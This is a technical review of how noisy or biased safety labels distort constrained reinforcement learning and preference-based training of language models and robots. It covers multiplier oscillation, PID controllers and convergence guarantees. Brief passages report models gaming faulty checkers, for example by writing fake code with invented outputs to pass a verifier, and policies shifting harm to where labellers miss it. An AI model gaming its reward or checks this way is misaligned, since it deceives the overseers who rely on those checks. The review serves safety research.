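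Closer evidence for the shrunken weight comes from language models trained on automatically checked answers to maths and coding problems. The reward is the checker's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derived the same expression for the average noisy reward: a constant plus the true average multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates.

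Whether the shrinkage matters depends on what else is in the objective. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed the case where the objective contains only the noisy verdict. If the factor is positive, wrong answers eventually die out and noise only slows the process. Intuitively, this is because multiplying the only quantity being maximised by 0.6 doesn't change where its maximum is. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In the paper's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted.

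Training usually also includes a fixed-weight penalty, though, for drifting too far from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, with this penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. In their tests on school maths problems, a small model reached 74.3% with a perfect checker, 71.1% when errors reduced the factor to 0.8, 62.2% at 0.3 and 48.4% at 0.1. Because the runs were finite, they can't fully separate slow learning from a worse endpoint. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether using more computing power to sample more answers per problem closes the gap, and found that the gap persisted. That result doesn't prove where very long training would settle either.

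The fixed-penalty design is always in the second situation because the task reward competes with the cost. A weaker cost signal will therefore generally change where training settles as well as how fast it gets there, unless a corner in the frontier holds the policy in place.

A cost model can remove some label errors, because the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the formulas are the error rates of whatever supplies the cost during training, which may not match the annotators' error rates. Suppose a cost model learns from annotators who get 10% of labels wrong at random. With enough data, it learns a probability of about 0.9 for harmful responses and 0.1 for safe ones, so a cut-off at 0.5 classifies both correctly. If the designer instead uses the raw probabilities as the cost, the average cost is still $\beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)J$, the same as with the annotators' labels.

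*TraCeS* (2025), a method that learns step-by-step costs from labels on whole episodes, is consistent with this. With up to 10% of labels wrong, its cost stayed near or below the limit on every task, and at 20% it rose modestly on some. Reward fell slightly. The paper attributes these results to noise making the method's estimates more cautious, so averaging out the errors may be only part of the explanation.

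### Tuned weights and long episodes

The penalised design's stability under false alarms depends on nobody adjusting $w$ after looking at the measured cost, but in practice people do. Ramirez and colleagues describe a task where a search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of a 50% sparsity target. Someone tuning a safety penalty this way compares *measured* harm with the target after each run.

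On the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier with 40% of harms missed, the measured rate at $w = 2.5$ is $0.6 \times 0.111 = 0.067$. This is above the target of 0.04, so the designer raises $w$. The measured rate reaches 0.04 at $w = 3.23$, where true harm is 0.067. The multiplier method arrives at the same values automatically. If the labels instead have 2% false alarms, the same procedure raises $w$ to 3.57 and lowers true harm to 0.020. With 5% false alarms, no weight meets the target. A designer will presumably stop raising $w$ at some point, but $\lambda$ will keep growing.

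A hand-tuned penalty therefore has the same shifted limit as a constraint. The two designs differ only if label quality changes after tuning, or if the penalty weight comes from something other than the noisy measurements, such as a small set of carefully checked labels or an earlier project with a better sensor.

The other assumption behind that stability is that false alarms cost every policy the same amount. That's reasonable for a chatbot that gets one label per response, but not for a robot that gets one label per step. If an episode has $T$ steps, of which $H$ are unsafe, the expected measured cost is

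$$\beta T + (1-\alpha-\beta)H.$$

When routes differ in length, false alarms penalize the longer ones. Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse in 100 steps, 2 of them unsafe, or take a completely safe detour of 400 steps. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, an average of 3.96 steps are labelled unsafe on the short route and 8 on the detour. The short route looks safer whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 0.7%. Both designs then push the robot towards the more dangerous route. If a crash ends the episode, it also ends the false alarms, which makes crashing early look less unsafe than it is.

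### Errors concentrated in some cases

So far $\alpha$ has been the same for all harms. Suppose instead that labellers miss 80% of harms on half of the prompts and none on the other half. If the policy is equally harmful on both halves, the overall missed-harm rate is still 40%. Let the return on each half be the square root of its harm rate, and let the total return be the average of the two. As before, $d = 0.04$ and $w = 2.5$.

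| Design | Harm on well-labelled half | Harm on badly labelled half | Overall harm | Overall harm if errors were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.173 | 0.067 |
| Penalised | 0.040 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.111 |

Both designs do much worse than the 40% missed-harm rate before training would suggest. On the badly labelled half, the penalty weight falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and the penalised policy becomes harmful every time. The constrained policy does less harm there because its multiplier rises to 4.33. But the higher multiplier applies to every prompt, so the policy becomes three times as strict as intended where the labels were fine. In both designs, the overall missed-harm rate rises to 77% because the policy shifts its harm to where labellers miss it.

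Fair classification is an analogous case, and there too wrong labels can harm cases that were labelled correctly. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, took a standard dataset with records of men and women and flipped 30% of the women's labels. They then required the classifier to find the same share of positive cases in both groups. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, so the group with untouched labels lost more. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

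A constraint can also look satisfied when it isn't. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one group has clean labels and a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong. The classifier finds 50% of the labelled positives in each group, which seems fair. Measured against the correct labels, it finds 50% of the positives in the clean group and 67% in the noisy one. They also give a formula in which this hidden gap is proportional to the difference in error rates. I would not rely on its exact numbers, since it gives 42% instead of 67% for the noisy group in their own example.

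The proof assumes that the classifier's output is independent of the true label given the noisy label, which is false here. The broader conclusion, that a constraint that looks satisfied is violated when error rates are unequal, doesn't depend on the formula.

Wang and colleagues' classifiers work on fixed data, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning chooses what it produces next and can drift towards outputs that are mislabelled. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic and planted specific faults in the checker. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. A fault that rejected correct answers in one format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

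Faults that made the checker accept wrong answers were more serious. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the models started writing fake code with made-up outputs, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen, and in one comparison the fault with the lower error rate did more damage.

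For safety labels, accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing a harm. If one kind of harm is never labelled, it adds nothing to the measured cost, so neither the constrained nor the penalised design discourages it. Raising $\lambda$ or $w$ doesn't help, because that only multiplies a cost of zero.

### Flipped preferences in a single learned reward

With a single learned reward, the errors are wrong choices in comparisons. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards, the margin $m$:

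$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If annotators would choose the better response with probability $p = 0.9$, the reward margin is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. When each choice is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the observed preference as $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 90% falls to 74%, and a reward model that fits the data learns a margin of only 1.05.

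| True preference | True margin | Preference after 20% flips | Learned margin | Share of margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 29% |

In the 90% case, this does about as much damage as halving the difference in quality between the two responses, which would turn 90% into 75% according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). The strongest preferences lose the most, because the learned margin can't exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ however obvious the right choice is. If annotators feel more strongly about harm than about helpfulness, flips will reduce the weight on harm relative to helpfulness even when they are spread evenly.

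The order of the responses survives, since 74% is still a majority. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that when good and bad responses are easy to tell apart and there is enough data, a model can still rank new pairs almost perfectly as the flip rate approaches one half. But a policy also has to trade harm against helpfulness, and that trade-off depends on the size of the margins.

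Suppose annotators prefer a safe response to an equally helpful harmful one 90% of the time, for a margin of 2.20. They prefer a very helpful response to a less helpful, equally safe one 82% of the time, for a margin of 1.5. Suppose too that the reward model learns these two effects from separate comparisons and adds them up. It then has to score a harmful but very helpful response against a safe but less helpful one:

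| Flips | Margin for helpfulness | Margin for safety | Response with higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 2.20 | Safe, by 0.70 |
| 20% of all comparisons | 0.80 | 1.05 | Safe, by 0.24 |
| 20% of safety comparisons only | 1.50 | 1.05 | Harmful, by 0.45 |

When flips affect all comparisons, both margins shrink and the safe response still wins, though by less. When they affect only the safety comparisons, the implied weight on harm falls by half while helpfulness keeps its full weight, so the harmful response wins. In this example, a flip rate of just over 10% is enough for that to happen. On the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier, the same proportional cut in the weight on harm would raise true harm from 4% to about 18%.

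In HH-RLHF, flipped labels seem to concentrate in pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They are rare overall but affect about 18% of these pairs. The single-reward design doesn't compare the resulting harm rate with a target, so the lower weight on harm can go unnoticed unless someone tests the finished policy.

An attacker can choose to corrupt the comparisons that matter most. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) allows an attacker to alter any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons and bounds how much worse the final policy can get. If the data cover all kinds of behaviour well, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under a weaker assumption about coverage, it shrinks only with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% only halves it. Both bounds are for the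 paper's own algorithms, which are designed to resist corruption, and ordinary reward-model training has no such guarantee.

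## How does label noise move the multiplier during training?

The formula for the shifted limit gives a constrained policy's final true harm rate if training settles. But training often doesn't settle, because the Lagrange multiplier λ keeps moving. Even with perfect labels, the dual update tends to push λ too high and then too low. Noisy labels make these swings larger, and biased labels can push λ steadily in one direction.

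### Why λ oscillates even with perfect labels

Dual updates accumulate, so λ is a running total of past violations, while the policy changes only a little per update. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes how λ grows large during a long period over the limit and stays large for a while after the policy has come back under it. Training then makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires, until λ has fallen so far that the violations return.

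The robot with two routes (costs of 40 and 10, a limit of 25 and λ* = 0.2) shows this exactly. Let $x$ be the robot's average cost minus 25, and let $t$ count updates. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta x.$$

According to the first equation, cost falls when λ is above 0.2 and rises when it is below, at a speed set by $k$. The second equation is the dual update. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

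$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -k\eta\,x,$$

which also describes a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. The swings never die out, and each cycle takes $2\pi/\sqrt{k\eta}$ updates. With $k = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, that is about 63 updates:

| Update | Average cost | λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.20 | Cost is over the limit, so λ rises |
| 16 | 25 | 0.35 | λ is too high, so cost keeps falling |
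| 31 | 10 | 0.20 | Cost is under the limit, so λ falls |
| 47 | 25 | 0.05 | λ is too low, so cost keeps rising |
| 63 | 40 | 0.20 | The cycle starts again |

The average cost over the whole cycle is exactly 25, but the robot is over the limit half the time. If training stops at update 63, the final policy takes the fast route every time.

In the table, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. Their equations also include damping, which comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. If there is enough damping in every direction, the swings die out. The two-route robot has none because its reward and cost both change in proportion to how often it takes the fast route.

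The order of the updates also affects the swings. In this linear model, they grow by about 37% per cycle if the policy and λ update simultaneously, each using the other's old value, but stay bounded if the updates alternate. Sohrabi and colleagues cite proofs of both results for a broader class of problems and use alternating updates for this reason.

Sohrabi and colleagues tested their own controller and several standard optimisers, including Adam and two momentum methods, on a classification task with constraints. They searched for the best settings for each. All the methods classified the training data perfectly, but only the controller found the right multipliers.

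A larger η shrinks the swings in cost. But in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, a high η also made λ fluctuate wildly from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward.

### PID control and later controllers

Stooke and colleagues noticed that the dual update is what engineers call an integral controller, since it responds only to the accumulated error. Thermostats and cruise control often use a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. Applied to λ, the rule is

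$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess cost, $I$ is the running total of past excesses, which cannot go below zero, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if cost fell. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule is the ordinary dual update.

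The integral term is still necessary because it is the only one that can hold λ at a positive value when cost is exactly at the limit. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and stops responding when the violation ends, which adds friction. In the linear model, the equation becomes

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + kK_P\frac{dx}{dt} + k\eta\,x = 0.$$

With $K_P = 0.02$, the two-route robot's cost falls from 40 to the limit in about 10 updates, dips to 23 and then settles at 25.

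The derivative term raises λ while cost is increasing, even if cost is still under the limit, so it can prevent a violation. Stooke and colleagues ignore falls in cost so that the term never slows an improvement. They warn that the term may cause instability.

In 2020, these controllers set a new state of the art on Safety Gym. On four tasks, adding proportional control reduced the total violation during training for every integral gain below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. On the hardest tasks the robots also kept most of their reward, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. (Later benchmarks give a more mixed picture of PID control.)

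Researchers have since changed each part of the rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillations with PID control, so they replaced the running total with a weighted average that gives old violations less and less weight. This keeps λ from rising sharply early in training. However, under their equation the average settles at the current excess of cost over the limit, so λ can stay positive only if cost stays above the limit.

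Sohrabi and colleagues drop the derivative term and smooth the proportional one. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds the latest change in cost to each dual update and calls this momentum. Over successive updates, these changes add up to the total change in cost, so apart from the multiplier's floor at zero, this is proportional control.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that continuously estimates the total disturbance to the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to cancel it. The controller starts with a limit equal to the current cost and smoothly tightens it to $d$, so by design it permits some violations early on. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations than earlier methods.

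Other systems use a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network can wrongly penalise safe states near hazards.

### Biased labels push λ in one direction

All these controllers take measured cost as their input, so none of them can correct a consistent labelling error. Suppose a robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, and its sensor raises a false alarm on 3% of safe steps. Even if the robot does nothing unsafe, its measured cost is 30 per episode, above the limit of 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, uses a step size of 0.035 for λ. With the plain dual update, λ gains $0.035 \times 5 = 0.175$ per update and reaches 17.5 after 100 updates. Stooke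 and colleagues divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep the policy's steps a reasonable size. At λ = 17.5, this would leave the reward with about 5% of its original weight.

Now suppose the robot takes 40 unsafe steps per episode and the sensor misses half of them. The measured cost is 20, 5 under the limit, so λ falls from 1 to 0 in six updates.

Both calculations assume a fixed policy. In practice, the second robot would become less careful as λ fell, until its measured cost reached 25 and its true cost reached 50. The first robot can't meet its limit, so its λ keeps rising.

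How fast λ moves depends on the optimiser. Ji and colleagues' single-agent methods update λ with Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent ones. Under a constant bias, λ would move by about 0.035 per update whether the measured cost was 5 or 50 over the limit. It would take 29 updates rather than six to fall from 1 to 0.

Because λ is a running total, bad labels can affect training even after they stop. If someone repairs the first robot's sensor after 100 updates, measured cost drops to zero and λ falls by $0.035 \times 25 = 0.875$ per update. The penalty, which came entirely from false alarms, takes 20 updates to reach zero.

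The running total also gives the dual update a simple guarantee. Every unit of excess cost adds η to λ, so over $K$ updates the average measured cost can exceed the limit by at most

$$\frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this for noisy updates. If λ stops growing, the average measured cost eventually meets the limit. But the robot whose sensor misses half of its unsafe steps would meet the limit on measured cost while its true cost was 50.

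The same paper shows that accurate cost measurements aren't enough either. It constructs a one-step problem in which the dual update correctly detects violations, but the cost model that guides the policy assigns no cost to the unsafe action. The policy remains unsafe because nothing in its training signal favours the safer action, so λ grows without bound.

The learner's own errors can also make cost estimates too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the cost estimate before it enters the PID rule. This helps when the critic underestimates recorded costs, but it doesn't address harm that nobody recorded.

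Label errors also slow the oscillation. If sensors miss 20% of unsafe steps, λ responds to violations at 80% of the usual speed, and the policy responds to λ at 80% of the usual speed. A full cycle for the two-route robot then takes 79 updates instead of 63, so each period over the limit lasts longer.

### Noise from small samples

Measured cost would be noisy even if every label were right, because each update uses only a small batch of behaviour. Suppose 4% of a language model's responses are harmful, the limit is also 4%, and each update measures harm on 64 responses. The standard error is

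$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{64}} \approx 0.024,$$

which is over half the limit. About 7% of batches contain no harmful responses at all, and about 11% contain five or more, which makes the policy look nearly twice as harmful as it is. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the limit would take 2,400 responses per update.

Random noise alone can start the oscillation. Suppose the two-route robot starts with the right λ and an average cost of 25, but its measured cost has a standard error of 5. Each update moves λ by about $0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$ in a random direction. Without damping, the swings grow with the square root of the number of updates, so after 900 updates λ typically swings by $0.005 \times \sqrt{900} = 0.15$, as much as it does in the table.

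Proportional control would damp this oscillation, but it adds noise directly to λ. With $K_P = 0.02$, the same measurement error shifts λ by about 0.1 at every update, half its correct value.

The derivative term is even more sensitive because it subtracts one noisy measurement from another. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.035 in the language-model example. The true harm rate might change by only 0.001 between updates, so the derivative term responds mostly to noise. It also ignores falls in the measured harm rate, so random falls don't cancel random rises. Even if the policy never changes, the average measured rise is about 0.014, with falls counted as zero.

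In their tuning advice, Ji and colleagues also warn that λ becomes overly sensitive to noise and may oscillate if $K_D$ is too large, and may respond too slowly to real changes if it is too small. They set $K_P$ to 0.1 and the other two gains to 0.01.

Stooke and colleagues smoothed out noise with a moving average for each of the two added terms. For the derivative, they also compared costs 15 updates apart, which gives a real trend time to build up. The average for the proportional term keeps 95% of its old value at each update. If the errors are independent, this removes about 84% of the noise, but the measurements it uses are on average 19 updates old. A delay this long can bring back the oscillation that proportional control was meant to prevent.

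Noise also rules out a simple fix for overshoot called a dual restart, which resets λ to zero as soon as the policy satisfies the constraint. Sohrabi and colleagues point out that a noisy estimate can trigger the reset by mistake. In the language-model example, a policy exactly at the 4% limit measures below it in about 52% of batches, so λ would drop to zero at more than half of updates.

### Why zero-mean noise doesn't average out

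If measured cost is too high as often as it is too low, the errors are mostly harmless in the long run for the plain dual update while λ is well above zero. But λ can't go below zero, so near that floor, measurements that are too high raise λ, while many of those that are too low have no effect.

Suppose a policy's true cost is below the limit by a slack $s$, so λ should be zero. At each update, λ drifts down by $\eta s$ and also moves up or down at random by about $\eta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of the cost. A random walk like this with a floor at zero has an average height of roughly

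$$\frac{(\eta\sigma)^2}{2\eta s} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2s}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $\sigma = 10$ and $s = 1$, the leftover multiplier is about 0.5. Training would then discourage any unsafe step that adds less than 0.5 to the reward, even though the limit allows it. The formula assumes a fixed policy and overstates the leftover multiplier unless $\sigma$ is much larger than $s$. In practice, the extra penalty makes the policy more cautious, which increases the slack and reduces the leftover multiplier.

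The leftover is proportional to η, so it vanishes if the step size shrinks towards zero. PID control has an error that smaller integral steps don't remove, because $K_P$ stays fixed. The integral term can fall to compensate for the noise if the limit binds, but if the policy is safely under the limit, the term may already be zero and can't fall further. With $K_P = 0.1$, no smoothing, and the same $\sigma$ and $s$, the proportional term alone leaves an average penalty of about 0.35.

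In augmented Lagrangian methods, noise can move the solution even when the limit binds. These methods calculate the penalty from both the stored multiplier and the current violation:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed scale. They then move λ towards this penalty. The violation term damps oscillation in much the same way as proportional control, but it also passes noise through the maximum at full strength, however small the steps are.

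*Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal–dual dynamics with sampled constraints* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves exactly when this causes a bias. Noise leaves the correct solution in place only if it never pushes the expression inside the maximum across zero. If the correct value of that expression is zero, any noise causes a bias. Normally distributed noise always causes one because it is unbounded. The bias always raises the average penalty, so it pushes the policy towards too much caution.

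Their example has a single number $x$ in place of a policy. The reward is $x - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = 1$, but a constraint requires $x \le 0$. The correct solution is $x = 0$ with λ = 1. If each measurement of $x$ is off by +2 or −2 with equal probability, and $\rho = 1$, the penalty at the correct solution is $1 + 2 = 3$ half the time. The other half, it would be $1 - 2 = -1$, but taking the maximum with 0 raises it to 0. The average penalty is therefore 1.5 instead of 1, so training pushes $x$ below 0.

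Training settles at $x = -0.5$ and λ = 1.5. The two possible penalties there are still 3 and 0, which average to 1.5, so λ stops moving. The slope of the reward is also 1.5, so $x$ stops moving too. In 32 runs of 20,000 updates, Liu and colleagues measured an average $x$ of −0.497. Noise of ±1 or less doesn't shift the solution.

Their remedy is to average the noise *before* taking the maximum. After each update, the algorithm measures the constraint again and blends the result into a running estimate:

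$$y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\,\hat{c},$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the new measurement and $\gamma$ is its weight. The penalty uses $y$ instead of the raw measurement. Both $\gamma$ and the policy's step size shrink over time, but the step size shrinks faster, so the estimate can keep up with the policy. For smooth convex problems, Liu and colleagues proved that this recursive estimation converges to a correct solution without needing larger batches. In the example, $x$ ended at 0.005 on average.

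They also compared methods on problems with four constraints and noise of up to 2 in either direction:

| Method | Average error in the objective | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented, raw measurements | 0.3687 | 0.0000 |
| Augmented, batches of four | 0.0959 | 0.0000 |
| Augmented, recursive estimate with constant γ | 0.0124 | 0.0029 |
| Augmented, recursive estimate with shrinking γ | 0.0053 | 0.0084 |
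| Plain dual update with shrinking steps | 0.0055 | 0.0104 |

With raw measurements, the method never broke a constraint, but it ended far from the best solution. Recursive estimation removed most of that error. The plain dual update did almost as well, so recursive estimation is mainly useful for people who want an augmented method's damping. The proof doesn't cover neural-network policies, whose training problems aren't convex. It also assumes that the measurements are right on average, but if labellers miss half of all harm, the running estimate settles at half the true value.

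### What a fixed penalty avoids

The fixed-penalty design has no multiplier, so label noise can't make its weight $w$ oscillate, accumulate false alarms or get stuck above zero. Sampling noise still makes individual policy updates less accurate, but no floor at zero clips the noise, so its effects cancel out on average. Biased labels still weaken the penalty, but it returns to full strength as soon as someone fixes them.

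In exchange, the designer gives up automatic correction. Stooke and colleagues note that the pressure to do harm can change as a robot gets better at earning reward, so the right penalty weight changes during training. The right weight also depends on the reward's units, so multiplying all rewards by 10 makes it 10 times as large. A working dual update will eventually find the new value, although Stooke and colleagues found that it took much longer unless they rescaled the objective. A fixed $w$ does not adjust, and the policy becomes more harmful even if every label is correct.

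## What do the convergence theorems guarantee when costs are corrupted?

A constrained method corrects its own penalty weight, and several theorems limit how much can go wrong in the meantime. They follow training for $K$ episodes and add up two quantities. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the limit, and violation is the cost in excess of the limit:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_R^* - J_R(\pi_k)\big), \qquad \text{violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

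Here $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, and $J_R^*$ is the reward of the best policy within the limit. If both totals grow more slowly than $K$ (sublinearly), the averages per episode shrink towards zero. Ordinary primal-dual methods keep both totals to roughly $\sqrt{K}$, so running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the averages to roughly a tenth. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives general conditions for such results. The policy updates and the dual updates must each have low regret, the value estimates must be accurate, and any cap on λ must be above its correct value, λ*.

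These totals can be low even when many episodes exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps and the policy alternates between 50 unsafe steps in one episode and none in the next. The excesses are +25 and −25, so after 1,000 episodes the total violation is zero, even though 500 of them had twice the permitted number of unsafe steps. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) attributes this error cancellation to the oscillation of the training method, not to a weakness in the proofs.

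The guarantee applies to a mixture of all the policies. Someone could save all 1,000 and pick one at random before each episode, for an average cost of 25. But people usually keep the last policy, and its cost here is either 50 or 0, depending on when training stops. The mixture also doesn't help a robot that learns in the real world, because a safe episode doesn't undo an earlier collision.

### Ruling out cancellation

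A stronger measure counts only the positive excesses, so safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. In the alternating run, this strong violation is 12,500 unsafe steps. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) showed that linear programming can keep the strong violation to about $\sqrt{K}$, but linear programming is slow on large problems. They left open whether a primal-dual method could keep it sublinear.

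*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives a $\sqrt{K}$ regret bound for an augmented Lagrangian method. However, the method requires a starting policy that is strictly under the limit and the size of that margin.

The 2024 method needs only the existence of such a policy. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and observations of reward and cost that are right on average. To stop the oscillation, it adds a small term to the Lagrangian:

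$$\tau\big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\tau$ is a small weight. The dual update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

so λ loses a small fraction of its value each time, which damps the swings.

The regularised problem has exactly one solution, and each round of updates multiplies the distance to it by about $1-\eta\tau$, apart from a small error. At that solution the policy slightly exceeds the cost limit, because λ stays constant only when $J_C - d = \tau\lambda$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the excess but also weakens the damping. The best compromise in the proof gives strong regret and strong violation of order $K^{0.93}$.

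This answered the open question, but the rate is very slow. Halving the guaranteed average violation takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes, whereas a rate of $\sqrt{K}$ would take four times as many. In practice the method seems to do better. In a simulation with five states and five actions, the ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking the constraint, while the regularised one settled down. The researchers tuned the regularised method's settings by hand, because the settings from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

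*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved the rate to $\sqrt{K}$. Its multiplier is zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit and $(H+1)/\rho$ when it isn't, so it doesn't accumulate past violations. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\rho$ is the Slater margin, which the designer has to supply.

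### Last-iterate convergence for language models

These results all apply to problems small enough for a table to list every state and action. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies language models trained to maximise a helpfulness score while keeping a safety score above a threshold, with the usual penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

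Their method is "optimistic" in that it predicts the next update and corrects for it. In their implementation, the dual update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. If cost was 15 over the limit at the last update and is 10 over now, the dual update uses 5 instead of 10, so λ stops rising sooner. *PPO-EAL* makes the same correction by adding the latest change in cost to each dual update.

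Li and colleagues prove that if the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the last iterate converges to the exact solution, and an upper bound on its error shrinks by a constant factor $r < 1$ per iteration. A neural network can't represent every distribution, and its updates come from samples, so its last iterate converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on approximation error and bias in the policy updates. The theorem multiplies the error term from each update by up to $2/(1-r)$, so at $r = 0.99$ the neighbourhood could be 200 times as large as that term.

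They also tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with step sizes large enough to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint, and the ordinary one did worse. Because the scores came from learned reward and safety models, these results are evidence of more stable training but not of less actual harm.

### Which assumptions wrong labels break

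| Assumption | Missed harms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are bounded | Holds | Holds |
| Recorded costs are right on average | Fails | Fails |
| Some policy is strictly under the limit | Holds | Fails if β is too high |
| The cost function stays the same throughout training | Holds if α is constant | Holds if β is constant |

If the error rates are constant, the recorded cost is a fixed function of what the policy does, so the convergence theorem applies to it, provided some policy keeps the recorded cost strictly under the limit. Once the robot whose sensor misses half of its unsafe steps has converged to a true cost of 50, another 10,000 episodes add about 250,000 unsafe steps over the limit, while the strong violation measured from the sensor's records barely grows. Last-iterate convergence doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the robot settles on the wrong cost.

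The neighbourhood in Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't account for label errors either. Their error term covers sampling noise and numerical approximation in the policy updates, which larger batches can reduce. The theorem takes the learned safety scores as given and assumes the averages in the dual update are exact. Fixing a safety model that learned from wrong labels requires more correct labels, not just larger batches.

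### False alarms and the Slater margin

The condition that some policy is strictly under the limit also determines how large λ* can be. Let $\bar\pi$ be the safest policy, with cost $d-\rho$. At λ*, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than the constrained optimum, so

$$J_R(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\rho \le J_R^*, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J_R^* - J_R(\bar\pi)}{\rho} \le \frac{\text{range of return}}{\rho}.$$

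In the two-route robot example, the optimal reward is 7, the slow route's reward is 4, and the margin is 15. The bound is $(7 - 4)/15 = 0.2$, which equals λ*.

Now take a language model whose safest policy, perhaps refusing every request, does no harm. With correct labels its margin is $d$, and false alarms cut it to $d-\beta$. With $d = 0.04$ and a range of return of 1, the bound rises quickly:

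| False-alarm rate β | Slater margin ρ | Bound on λ* | λ* on the √J frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 33 | 2.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 0.039 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 16.1 |

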